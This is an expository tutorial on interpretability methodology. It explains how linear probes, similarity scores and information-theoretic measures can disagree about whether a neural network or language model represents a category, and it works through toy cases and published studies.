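# Orthogonal or absent: how to tell whether a representation holds a category it does not align with

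## What it means to hold a category and to align with it

Neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers often study a system through its representations. A representation is the list of numbers with which a system responds to an input, such as the firing rates of two hundred neurons while an animal looks at a photograph, or the values of a few thousand units in a language model at the end of a sentence. Researchers often ask whether these numbers carry a particular category, meaning a property of the input such as who is speaking or which emotion a story conveys. They have two kinds of tool for answering this, and the two can disagree completely. A probe is a classifier trained to predict the category from the numbers. An alignment or similarity measure scores how much the category shapes the layout of the responses, or how closely its directions match some reference.

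A common mistake is to conclude from a near-zero similarity score that a network does not represent a category. A simple classifier fitted to the same representations can still predict the category almost without error.

*Whether, Not Which* (Keeman, 2026) reports both similarity and probe results for one language model, the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B. Keeman, a clinical psychologist, wrote 96 short stories that each convey one of eight emotions without using any emotion word, and compared them with 80 texts that do use such words. The average cosine similarity between a text with emotion words and a story without them (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle) was 0.956 when the emotions matched and 0.958 when they differed, so by this measure emotion made no difference. Yet a linear probe trained only on the texts with emotion words could sort the stories with a score of 0.921, where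 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and a probe trained on the stories themselves reached 0.987. Keeman calls the similarity analysis exploratory, and the effect size reported for the 0.002 gap has the opposite sign, so the third decimal is unreliable. That discrepancy is too small to affect the contrast with the probe results.

### Points, directions and right angles

A system with three units responds to each input with three numbers, such as x = (10, −1, 1), which are the coordinates of a point in space. A thousand inputs give a cloud of a thousand points. Real systems have far more units, so nobody can picture the space, but the same arithmetic applies with more terms.

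A direction is an arrow of length 1, such as v = (0.6, 0.8, 0). We project x onto v by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results, which gives 6 − 0.8 + 0 = 5.2. This sum, called the inner product, measures how far x lies along v. Two directions are orthogonal, or at right angles, when their inner product is zero. For example, (0.8, −0.6, 0) is orthogonal to v because 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. A point can then move any distance along one direction without changing its projection onto the other. A subspace is a set of such directions taken together, for example a line or a plane through the origin.

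The variance along a direction is the average squared distance of the projections from their mean. The first principal component is the direction of greatest variance, the second is the direction of greatest variance among those at right angles to the first, and so on. When a paper shows a representation as a two-dimensional scatter plot, the axes are usually the first two principal components.

A linear probe projects the units' activity onto an axis by computing a weighted sum, then predicts one label above a threshold and the other below it. *Neural tuning and representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Wei, 2021) describes neurons in the same terms. A linear decoder projects the population's response onto an axis, and a single neuron's tuning is the projection onto one particular axis. Rotating the whole cloud of responses changes every neuron's tuning but preserves all the distances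 between points. If the noise is equal in every direction, the rotation also preserves everything a linear decoder can recover, so a representation can hold a category without a unit dedicated to it.

### Four systems that look alike

The category is a label c, equal to +1 for half the inputs and −1 for the rest. A second property, s, is also +1 or −1 and is unrelated to c. The variable a and every noise term are each set to +1 or −1 by a coin toss, which keeps the arithmetic exact. Four systems receive the same inputs, and each responds to every input with three numbers.

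| Case | Response | Share of variance c accounts for | Mean squared distance: same c / different c | Accuracy of a fitted linear probe | Accuracy if the probe also gets coordinate 2 × coordinate 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, aligned | (10c, noise, noise) | 98% | 4 / 404 | 100% | 100% |
| B, orthogonal | (10s, c, noise) | 1% | 202 / 206 | 100% | 100% |
| C, held nonlinearly | (10s, a, a·c) | 0% | 204 / 204 | 50% | 100% |
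| D, absent | (10s, noise, noise) | 0% | 204 / 204 | 50% | 50% |

The first coordinate has variance 100 and the other two have variance 1 each, so the first principal component is the first coordinate in every case and accounts for 100/102 of the total variance. Drawn to scale, plots of B, C and D all show two tight clumps 20 units apart, one for each value of s, with both values of c mixed evenly through each clump. Without the labels, all four clouds, including A, are identical, because each has an eighth of its points at each corner of the box (±10, ±1, ±1). No method that ignores c, including principal component analysis, can tell them apart.

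Using the labels helps only if the score is sensitive enough. In Case B, the squared distance between two inputs with different labels is 2 percent larger than between two inputs with the same label. With a few hundred noisy measurements, the noise could easily hide that difference.

The linear probe distinguishes B from D. Weights of (0, 1, 0) ignore the first coordinate, however large it is, and return c. The same probe fails on case C. Both values of c there have the same average response, so a standard fitting method such as logistic regression settles on weights of zero and does no better than chance. (A cut placed by hand can correctly label at most three of the four combinations of the last two coordinates, or 75 percent.) But the product of the last two coordinates is a·a·c = c, because a² = 1, so the representation contains complete information about c in a form that no weighted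 sum can fully extract.

The angle between a category's direction and the first principal component can also mislead. In Case B the direction of c is (0, 1, 0), at right angles to the first principal component. Cases C and D have no such direction because the two label averages coincide. In a finite sample, however, the averages will differ slightly by chance, and because the first coordinate varies ten times as much as the others, this difference will mostly point along the first coordinate. A program that reports the angle will then show strong alignment for a category that is absent.

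Trained networks readily produce Case B. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks on 32 binary inputs to give two answers: the value of one input (easy), and whether the sum of four others is odd or even (hard). The networks answered both perfectly on new data. In the last layer before the output, the easy answer accounted for over 50 percent of the variance and the hard one for around 5 percent, according to the follow-up by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), *Representation biases*. A plot of the first two principal components shows two clusters, split by the easy answer alone. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only those two components, accuracy on the easy answer was unaffected, but accuracy on the hard one fell to chance. It rose above chance only when they kept at least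 four. Because the networks answered correctly and the output step is a weighted sum, the hard answer must be linearly readable in that last layer. It was not linearly readable at the input, where it is a product of four signs (a larger version of Case C), so training turned a Case C into a Case B.

A similar example to Case C involves the board game Othello. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments by Nanda and colleagues on a network trained on records of Othello moves. Linear probes for whether a stone was black or white were only 62 to 75 percent accurate, while probes for whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99 percent. A stone's color is the product of two two-valued facts, whose stone it is and which color the mover plays. An analyst who tested only for black and white would have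 missed a nearly perfect linear code for a slightly different category.

### Orthogonal to what?

Researchers often call a category "orthogonal" without saying what it is orthogonal to. The literature has at least three candidates: the directions of another category, the directions of greatest variance, and the directions that drive the system's output.

Speech models give a clear example of two categories represented in orthogonal directions. Liu, Tang and Goldwater (2023), in *Self-supervised Predictive Coding Models Encode Speaker and Phonetic Information in Orthogonal Subspaces*, studied networks trained on raw audio to predict what comes next. They averaged the responses for each speaker, and separately for each phone (an individual speech sound), and used the principal components of each set of averages as the speaker and phone directions. In the largest model, the top 20 speaker directions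 had an average inner product of only 0.13 with their best-matching phone directions. A linear probe on the same representation still identified the speaker, out of 40, with an error rate of 0.45 percent. Mohamed, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Orthogonality and isotropy of speaker and phonetic information in self-supervised speech representations*, found strong orthogonality in all six trained models they examined. They note that orthogonality is desirable because it lets a later stage separate the two kinds of information easily.

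*Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces* (Choi, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) shows that a single frame of these models, covering a small fraction of a second, carries features of the previous, current and next phone together. If "voiced" had the same direction for all three positions, the sum could not show which phone was voiced. The models avoid this ambiguity by using nearly orthogonal directions for the three positions. A near-zero score between two of these directions is therefore a sign that the model stores the positions separately, not that it lacks the category.

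Most plots and overall similarity scores respond to the directions of greatest variance. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, tested how well the representation in DINOv3, an image model, predicts the positions of people and animals in drawn scenes, and how well the positions predict the representation. A linear probe on the representation accounted for 88 percent of the variance in the positions, while the best linear prediction from the positions accounted for 18 percent of the variance in the representation. The second percentage could not have come close to 100, since twelve position values can fill at most twelve directions. But in one of the two drawing styles, the positions accounted for 21 percent when the maximum possible was 61, and most of the variance concerned something other than position. The two measures also ranked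 three sizes of DINOv3 in opposite orders: from the smallest to the largest, the probe improved from 86 to 91 percent while the positions' share of the variance fell from 26 to 17.

The leading directions of a representation can carry rather dull information. Kaufman, Seely and colleagues (2016), in *The Largest Response Component in the Motor Cortex Reflects Movement Timing*, found that the largest component of motor-cortex activity reflected when a movement happened, not which movement it was. In language models, *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that a few "rogue" dimensions, sometimes under 1 percent of the total, dominate cosine similarity. These dimensions, which correspond to s in the toy example, are associated with word position and punctuation and do not dominate the model's behavior to the same degree. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) showed in *What Representational Similarity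 Measures Imply about Decodable Information* that scores comparing two whole representations, such as centered kernel alignment (CKA), are in effect averages over many possible linear readouts, so one category can count for very little in the score.

The third reference is the output. In *Constraints on neural redundancy*, ten numbers summarizing neural activity set the two-dimensional velocity of a cursor through a fixed weighted sum. This leaves eight dimensions, called the null space of the readout, in which activity can change without changing the cursor's velocity. The brain appears to use such a space. Before a movement starts, motor-cortex activity builds up in directions orthogonal to those that drive the muscles. *Brain-wide dynamics linking sensation to action during decision-making* takes this finding as the starting point for a search across many brain regions.

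Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representation to Readout*, made a comparable measurement in a language model. At each layer, they fitted a linear probe to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) and also applied the model's own output map to the same activations. In early layers, the probe beat a baseline that used only token frequencies, while the output map did worse than that baseline. They caution that part of this gap arises because early layers do not yet share the output map's coordinates, so the gap's absolute size means little.

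High variance and influence on the output are separate, as Case B shows. If the next stage computes its answer from the second coordinate alone, c completely determines the answer with 1 percent of the variance, while s has no effect despite accounting for 98 percent. If the next stage reads the first coordinate instead, the roles swap, although the representation has not changed. The hard answer in the networks of Lampinen and colleagues is an example of the first situation, because it accounts for little variance but fully controls one output.

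### The question each test answers

Cases B, C and D call for different tests, and so do the three references.

- Stating the claim: which category, in which representation, is usable by which family of probes, and orthogonal to what?
- Testing for presence: can a probe predict the category on new inputs better than chance?
- Comparing with overall similarity: how much could this category have moved the score in the first place?
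- Checking the angle: would noise, a small sample or sheer dimensionality have produced the same near-zero value?
- Interpreting the angle: does it describe how the responses move when the category changes, or only the weights that a probe uses to recover it?
- Removing the subspace: once those directions are gone, can a probe still find the category elsewhere?
- Testing for use: does the system's output change when someone changes the category's directions and nothing else?

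## Stating the claim so that it can be tested

We can test the claim "This layer carries no information about emotion" only if we specify a reader, meaning a procedure that tries to recover the category from the layer's numbers. In Case C, for example, a linear probe cannot recover c, but a probe that also receives the product of two coordinates can.

The strictest version of the claim is that no decoder of any kind could predict the category from the representation better than by guessing. Information theory defines this version exactly.

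### Information for an unlimited reader

Let C be the category and R the representation. The entropy of C, H(C) = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c), measures in bits how uncertain the label is before anyone looks at R. A label that is +1 or −1 with equal probability has an entropy of 1 bit. H(C | R) is the average uncertainty that remains for a reader who knows R and makes the best possible use of it. Mutual information is the difference:

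I(R; C) = H(C) − H(C | R)

It is zero only if R and C are statistically independent, in which case no procedure can beat guessing.

Suppose R is a single number that equals c nine times in ten and −c otherwise. The remaining uncertainty about C is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.469 bits, so the mutual information is 0.531 bits. If a second stage then flips the sign of R at random one time in ten, the result is wrong whenever exactly one of the two stages flips. This happens 18 percent of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), and the mutual information falls to 0.320 bits. By the data processing inequality, a stage that computes R′ from R alone cannot raise the mutual information, so I(R′; C) ≤ I(R; C). A representation therefore never carries more information about a category than the input did.

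In the toy systems, the response carries 1 bit about c in Cases A, B and C, and 0 bits in Case D. Mutual information therefore distinguishes C from D, which the linear probe could not do.

### Different prompts, different states

For most large language models, a theorem already settles the question for the unlimited reader. These models are decoder-only transformers, networks that process text from left to right and predict the next token from the state (the vector of activations) at the last token. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that, with probability one, such a network gives different prompts different last-token states.

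The theorem requires a finite vocabulary and a finite maximum prompt length. Every component must be real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around every point. Smooth activation functions such as GELU qualify, but ReLU does not because it has a kink at zero. The initial weights must come from a continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian, and training must consist of a finite number of gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

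The proof takes two different prompts and treats the squared distance between their last-token states as a function of the weights. Every component of the network is analytic, so this function is too, and an analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, as a curve in a plane has no area. To rule out the first case, Nikolaou and colleagues construct one setting of the weights that separates the two prompts. If the prompts differ in their last token, the network passes on that token's embedding and position. If they differ only earlier, one attention head copies the first mismatched token to the last position. Randomly drawn weights therefore produce a collision, two prompts with the same state, with probability zero. This holds for all pairs of prompts together because there are finitely many.

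The weights still follow a continuous distribution after any finite number of gradient steps, so training has zero probability of steering them into a collision. This is because each step is an analytic map that, outside a set with no volume, bends and stretches the space of weights without flattening it.

Nikolaou and colleagues also searched for collisions in trained models. They compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found none. The smallest distance in the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001, and the collision threshold was 0.000001. For two smaller models, they then appended every token in the vocabulary to each of the ten prompts with the closest states. They checked more than 343 billion pairs per model and again found no collisions.

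Exceptions can be built deliberately, by giving two tokens exactly the same embedding so that swapping them changes nothing downstream. Rounding is a more practical concern, because the proof does not cover the finite-precision arithmetic used in real training. Nikolaou and colleagues nevertheless found no collisions in models whose weights they rounded to 8 or 4 bits. Rounding the states themselves is more damaging. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) reports no collisions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct when the states are stored at 8 bits, but 1,713 colliding pairs at 4 bits, mostly in the deeper layers. Finer rounding is safer because the states all stay distinct if each moves by less than m/2, where m is the distance between the closest two. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, rounding to steps of size δ can move a point by up to 32δ, so only steps smaller than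 m/64 are guaranteed to be safe.

If every prompt has its own state, the state determines the prompt and therefore every category that depends on the text alone, such as its language, whether it contains a negation, or which emotion Keeman assigned to a story. For these categories H(C | R) = 0, and the mutual information is as high as it can be. So a clean last-token state does hold information about such a category in Shannon's sense, but this is nearly trivial, because the theorem also applies to an untrained network with random weights.

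### Where information can really be missing

The theorem does not help with labels that the input does not determine. The text of a review does not fix the reviewer's age, so no representation of the text can fix it either. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) measures how much this matters in a case where the best possible score is known. Garg trained transformers on simulated meta-analyses, which combine the results of several studies. The network received each study's reported effect and sampling variance, but not the heterogeneity, meaning how much the true effect differs between studies. The best possible prediction from the full input could account for 76 percent of the variance in heterogeneity, and a probe on the largest network reached 64 percent. On data where sampling noise dominated, the probe's score fell to 34 percent because the data contained less information, not because the representation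 was damaged. The best possible score had also fallen, to 40 percent, so the probe was recovering about the same share of what was available (84 percent before, 85 after).

Noise also destroys information. A recording of two hundred neurons is a noisy sample of a much larger population, and no injectivity theorem covers it. In *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, Bell (2026) trained a network to reconstruct text from GPT-2's hidden states. The network exactly recovered 94 percent of the prompts from clean states and none after Bell added random noise, which was stronger in the coordinates that matter less for GPT-2's predictions.

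A failed reconstruction shows only that one method of reading the representation failed, as another of Bell's experiments illustrates. Bell designed noise to defeat an attacker who identifies a prompt by finding the closest state in a bank of candidates. On Mistral-7B, this attacker succeeded 7 percent of the time, compared with 93 to 95 percent under other kinds of noise that disturbed the model's predictions equally. But an attacker who knew the shape of Bell's noise and gave less weight to the noisiest directions succeeded 100 percent of the time.

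Pooling and compression can remove information even without noise. Averaging the input embeddings of "dog bites man" gives the same vector as "man bites dog", so no probe can recover who bit whom from it. An analyst who keeps only two principal components may discard the category along with the other dimensions, as happened to the hard answer in the networks of Lampinen and colleagues. The model's output step may also lose information. Earlier probes of hidden states recovered facts that the next-token predictions do not contain, including the correct answer when the model gave a false one. *What do your logits know?* (2026) examines how much of this information survives in the logits, the scores from which the model chooses its next token.

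### In principle and in practice

States can be distinct without necessarily being legible, although Nikolaou and colleagues did build an algorithm, SipIt, that recovers prompts exactly. The state at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point, so SipIt tries first tokens until one reproduces the first state, fixes that token, and moves on to the second. It made no errors on 100 GPT-2 prompts of 20 tokens each. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, used a slower search that can detect its own mistakes. It recovered 66.9 percent of 10-token prompts exactly, and 97.5 percent when it ran longer and considered more candidates.

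Both methods need the model's weights and the states at every position, whereas the theorem is about the last state alone. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, SipIt checks at most a million candidates for a 20-token prompt (20 × 50,000). Someone who has only the last state and tries every prompt would have to check up to 50,000²⁰ candidates, or about 10⁹⁴. Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient algorithm for that setting to future work.

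Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, froze each language model and trained a second network to reconstruct the input from the last token's final state, with training limited to about 24 hours on one H100 processor. For a Llama model with a billion parameters, the second network recovered 34.8 percent of the tokens in 16-token inputs but only 5.3 percent in 512-token inputs. For a smaller transformer, training on next-token prediction raised recovery only from 4.7 to 5.0 percent. The same procedure recovered 33.5 percent from a transformer trained to reproduce its input, so a weak second network does not explain these figures. Badger accepts that practically every model gives distinct outputs for distinct inputs in a finite dataset, but counts a model as invertible only if someone can feasibly find the inverse.

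Recovering text verbatim is much harder than reading one category, so a reader that misses 95 percent of the tokens might still identify the language every time. Badger's results therefore do not show that any particular category is unreadable, though they do show that a proof of distinct states gives little idea of what an actual reader can extract.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replaced the unlimited reader with a stated family of predictors, V. Each predictor f takes a representation and returns a probability for every possible label. Its loss on an example is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the true label, which is 0 bits for a certain and correct prediction and 1 bit for a fifty-fifty guess. The uncertainty that remains for the family is the lowest average loss its members can approach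 (inf, below, stands for this lower limit and E for the average):

H_V(C | R) = inf_{f ∈ V} E[−log₂ f[R](C)]

H_V(C | ∅) is the same quantity when the predictors do not see R. The usable information is the reduction:

I_V(R → C) = H_V(C | ∅) − H_V(C | R)

If V contains every possible function, this quantity is the mutual information. If V contains only linear predictions with Gaussian errors of a fixed size, it is proportional to R², the share of variance a linear regression explains. Xu and colleagues require that predictors be able to ignore R, which guarantees that the quantity is never negative.

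For example, if two labels are equally common, a probe that assigns 90 percent probability to whichever label it predicts, and is right nine times in ten, has an average loss of 0.469 bits. If no other probe in its family does better, the usable information is 0.531 bits. The mutual information is at least that large, and may be larger because a probe outside the family might do better. A probe's success therefore shows that the information is available to every family that includes that probe, but its failure doesn't rule out that a stronger probe would succeed.

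In Case C, the usable information for logistic regression is 0 bits, a condition called linear guardedness. Adding a fourth coordinate that contains the product of the second and third raises it to 1 bit, while the mutual information stays at 1 bit throughout. This is consistent with the data processing inequality, because a reader with unlimited computation gains nothing from processing it could have done itself. A linear reader cannot multiply, so it can gain usable information when an earlier stage computes the product. The networks of Lampinen and colleagues did this kind of processing when they turned the hard answer from a Case C into a Case B. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AlphaZero, a game-playing system that reached superhuman play through computation, starting with only the rules and a learning algorithm and no human games.

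Usable information is also easier to estimate than mutual information, which is notoriously difficult to estimate from samples in high dimensions. Xu and colleagues derived a bound on the error in estimating usable information. The bound grows with the complexity of the family of predictors and typically varies inversely with the square root of the sample size, so four times as many examples halve the bound.

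Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, found that standard similarity scores also estimate the information usable by particular families of decoders. Suppose one representation is a copy of another with a single axis stretched tenfold. The two are different under a comparison that allows only rotations, but equivalent under one that allows any linear map.

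### Present but unreadable

Xu and colleagues consider the extreme case of a text and its RSA-encrypted version. With unlimited computing power, anyone who has the public key can recover the text, so both versions have the same mutual information with any label, such as the topic. For a practical language-processing program, the encrypted version has close to zero usable information about the label, and decryption raises that amount.

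Case C is a small example of this. Its third coordinate, a·c, is the message c scrambled by a random key a, and its second coordinate is the key. Without the second coordinate, the third alone is a fair coin toss whatever c is, so the information is absent for every reader. Real ciphers are much harder to undo than a single multiplication. Finzi and colleagues describe the same limit for strong pseudorandom generators, which expand a short seed into a long sequence. Without the seed, no reader restricted to polynomial time, which covers practically any program anyone could run, can tell the output from coin tosses, so replacing a linear probe with a larger network would not help.

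Homomorphic encryption shows that a system could use a category at every stage of its computation even if every practical probe for that category failed. It allows arbitrary computations on encrypted data, and each step produces an encrypted version of the result that the ordinary computation would have given. Lampinen and colleagues, who discuss this case, note that such computation is generally too slow for many practical uses, and suggest that similar constraints may push brains and trained networks toward simpler formats. Homomorphic encryption is therefore unlikely to explain what a failed probe has missed, but its possibility means that the failure of every probe would not prove that the system does not use the category.

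### A template for the claim

A testable claim has five parts. The example below is a claim of absence about a speech model.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Category | Which of 40 people is speaking, according to the corpus labels |
| Representation | The top layer's activations, averaged over each sentence, at full precision |
| Population of inputs | Read English sentences, equally many per speaker, none of them used to train the probe |
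| Family of readers | Linear classifiers trained on 10,000 labeled sentences |
| Smallest effect that matters | 2 percentage points above the 2.5 percent that guessing achieves |

The full claim is that, on such sentences, no linear classifier trained on 10,000 examples identifies the speaker from the averaged top-layer activations more than 4.5 percent of the time. Changing any part of this gives a different claim. For instance, individual frames might still carry information that the averaging removed, and noisy telephone calls might reveal less about the speaker than studio recordings.

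The smallest effect matters most for claims of absence, because no finite test can show that an accuracy is exactly 2.5 percent. If a probe identifies 5 of 200 test sentences correctly, it scores 2.5 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval extends to 5.7 percent, so the claim remains open. If it identifies 50 of 2,000, it has the same score but the interval ends at 3.3 percent, which is good evidence that this probe's accuracy is below the limit. It is weaker evidence about the whole family of probes, since a better-fitted probe might score higher.

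Guessing is also not always the right baseline, so a probe's controls should include a baseline built from simple information, such as the length of a text. Garg recommends naming this information in advance and measuring how much the representation adds to what the information already predicts. Against baselines computed from the input text alone, some claims in four well-known language-model studies held up, while the text largely explained others.

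A claim about orthogonality needs a sixth part, the reference, which is what the category is orthogonal to. "Speaker is orthogonal" then becomes "the directions that separate these 40 speakers are nearly at right angles to the directions that separate the phones, in this layer and on these sentences".

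## Testing whether the category can be read out

Once an analyst knows which category, representation and family of readers the claim covers, they can train a probe from that family and check its predictions on new inputs. Fitting the probe takes a few lines of code, but ruling out other explanations for a high or low score is harder.

### The basic procedure

A reliable test requires splitting the data by source before fitting anything. A source is anything that makes examples resemble each other for reasons unrelated to the category, such as a document, a recording session or a sentence template. If frames from one session are in both the training and the test data, the probe can identify the session and output its label. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, probed six language models for the gender, race, religion and age of people mentioned in a sentence.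 For each attribute, they built 340 pairs of sentences that differed only in a word such as "man" or "woman", and kept both sentences in each pair on the same side of every split.

The next step is to fit a linear probe, usually logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, using only the training data to set the penalty, and then score the probe on the held-out data. Accuracy is misleading when one label is much more common, since a probe that always predicts "no" is 90 percent accurate if 90 percent of the labels are "no". Many studies therefore report the AUC, the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking, whatever the mix of labels.

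A permutation test shuffles the labels, reruns the whole analysis, and repeats this many times. If k of N shuffled runs score at least as high as the real one, the p-value is (k + 1)/(N + 1). Each shuffled run has to repeat every selection step the analyst carried out with the real labels. Someone who reports the best of 40 layers must also take the best of 40 layers in each shuffled run, because running more tests makes a false positive more likely. With 24 independent tests at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or 71 percent.

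Textbook formulas are less reliable than these reruns. Hai and Li ran their whole pipeline on pure noise, aiming for 5 percent false positives. When they treated five re-splits of the same data as five independent results, they got 22 to 37 percent. The standard formula for a single AUC still gave 7 to 11 percent, because in cross-validation the examples scored by one probe also help train the probes that score other examples. They had to widen the formula's standard error by 40 percent to get below 5 percent.

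Richer probes, such as a small network with one hidden layer, are worth trying only after that, on the same splits. They often add nothing. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026), the AUCs of linear and nonlinear probes for false answers differed by at most 0.01 in all 12 comparisons.

### Why the training score is worthless

A linear probe on d units can fit any assignment of two labels to d + 1 or fewer examples, unless the points happen to line up in some special way. With two units, for example, a straight line can separate three points however they are labeled, as long as they do not all lie on one line. This works because the probe has d + 1 adjustable numbers, a weight for each unit and a threshold, and fitting each label exactly adds only one equation for them to satisfy. Even with 2(d + 1) examples, which is 8,194 for a layer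 with 4,096 units, half of all possible labelings are perfectly separable.

A perfect training score on a few hundred sentences is no evidence of what the layer represents. In one of Hai and Li's experiments, 70 percent of the sentences mentioned no group at all and were labeled by coin toss, yet the training AUC was still about 1 at every sample size. With 300 sentences in the dataset, the probes scored between 0.67 and 0.73 on held-out sentences.

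Distances between groups mislead in the same way. With 300 examples in 768 dimensions and no true difference between two groups, the usual formula put the groups 3.24 standard deviations apart, which would correspond to an AUC of 0.99. When Hai and Li estimated the difference on separate halves of the data, the AUC fell to 0.50, which is chance level.

### Did the probe find the category or learn it?

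Testing on held-out data shows whether a probe has memorized examples but not whether it has memorized words, because the same words occur in the training and held-out data. Suppose the category is part of speech. If the word can be identified from its representation, a flexible probe can learn each word's usual part of speech and score well even if the representation contains no grammatical information.

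Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well probes can memorize. They gave every distinct word a random tag, the same one wherever the word appears, and trained probes to predict it. The language model they studied, ELMo, had never seen these tags, so a probe could only succeed by memorizing each word's tag. Ordinary shuffling would give the same word different tags in different places and leave nothing to memorize. They define selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one.

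| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer raises accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 points on the random one. Selectivity can also rank layers differently from accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), possibly because word identity is easier to read from the first.

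A control task should reproduce the shortcut available in the data, which may be something other than word identity. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning will succeed. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could score well using position alone. One control therefore gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the layers in the main analysis beat the shuffled-label control, by an average of 0.26 to 0.28 AUC.

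Low selectivity can come from the representation rather than the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests a probing method that scored 74 percent on random tags. That score would make it the least selective of the probes compared, but the paper's other tests ranked it as the most selective. The representation can help with random tags, contrary to the control task's assumption, because it contains the identity of the word. When a representation makes words easy to tell apart, any mapping from words to tags is easier to learn.

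Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with a measure of effort, the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the representations. A label to which the probe gave probability p takes −log₂ p bits. In the online version, the sender transmits a first block of labels uncompressed, and both sides train the same probe on it. The sender uses that probe to encode the next block, then both sides retrain on all the labels sent so far, and the process repeats.

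Suppose there are 1,000 labels, equally split between two values. The first 100 take 100 bits to encode. If a probe trained on those 100 needs 0.5 bits per label for the next 300, and one trained on 400 needs 0.2 bits per label for the last 600, the total is 100 + 150 + 120 = 370 bits. A probe that has to memorize the labels learns more slowly. If it needed 0.95 and 0.6 bits per label at those two stages, the total would be 745 bits, even if it eventually became just as accurate. A second version of the method, the variational code, explicitly includes the complexity of the probe's weights in the total. The two versions gave similar results.

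On one ELMo layer, accuracy was 97.5 percent for real tags and 91.9 percent for random ones, but the description lengths were much further apart, at 85 and 470 kilobits. On the layer below, accuracy was lower for real tags (93.7 percent) than for random ones (96.3 percent), but the description length was still shorter for real tags, at 163 kilobits compared with 267.

Researchers disagree about how strong a probe should be. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) treats probing as estimating mutual information, so the best probe is the strongest one available. But by the data processing inequality, no layer could then score higher than the original sentence. *Conditional probing* (2021) concludes that mutual information was the wrong target and instead measures usable information beyond a baseline. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) limits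 the data the probe learns from rather than the family of probes. With very few examples, high-dimensional representations such as BERT's made less information available than a simple frequency table.

The right probe depends on the claim. Claiming that the category is absent requires the strongest probe the data can support, whereas claiming that the network itself has worked out the category requires the weakest probe that succeeds and a comparison with the same probe run on the network's input. In the Othello example, a nonlinear probe that recovered stone color might have done the multiplication itself, so its success would not show that the network had computed color. Reporting scores for several sizes of probe lets readers judge both claims.

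### A perfect score for the wrong category

None of these controls rules out a confound, another property that varies with the label throughout the dataset. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) asked whether the language model Qwen3-14B represents different kinds of reasoning differently. They took 250 problems from each of three benchmarks: LogiQA 2.0 for deduction, ARC-Challenge for induction, and αNLI for abduction (choosing the best explanation). Each kind of reasoning therefore came from a single dataset with its own vocabulary, topics and layout.

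At layer 32 of 40, a linear probe on the last token of the prompt identified the kind of reasoning with 100 percent cross-validated accuracy, and not one of 5,000 shuffles did as well. A probe for the source dataset also reached 100 percent, as it had to, because the two sets of labels are the same. αNLI offers two answer options and the others four, but this alone does not explain the result, since the probe remained nearly perfect on the two four-option datasets. (Sahoo and colleagues report 33.3 percent for a classifier that received only the number of options. That is puzzling, since the number identifies every αNLI problem and a guess gets half of the others, for a total of 67 percent.)

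As their main control, Sahoo and colleagues predicted the hidden states from the source dataset, the number of options and the length of the response, and subtracted the prediction. Accuracy on what remained fell to 33.5 percent, where chance is 33.3. They conclude that the separation came entirely from format. But subtracting whatever the source predicts removes the average difference between the three groups, and so removes nearly everything a linear probe could use. The result would have been the same even if the layer had contained a perfect code for the kind of reasoning. They acknowledge that this control may remove genuine signal, and leave a version without the source variable to future work.

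They also ran a causal test, adding the vector from one group's average to another's while the model worked on problems it had previously got wrong. The model then solved 40.0 percent of them, compared with an average of 31.7 percent for 20 random vectors of the same length. Five of the random vectors did at least as well, so p = 6/21 = 0.286. With 20 random vectors, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so the chosen vector had to beat every random one to pass at the 5 percent level. With that threshold and at most 15 problems, the test would probably have missed a modest real effect.

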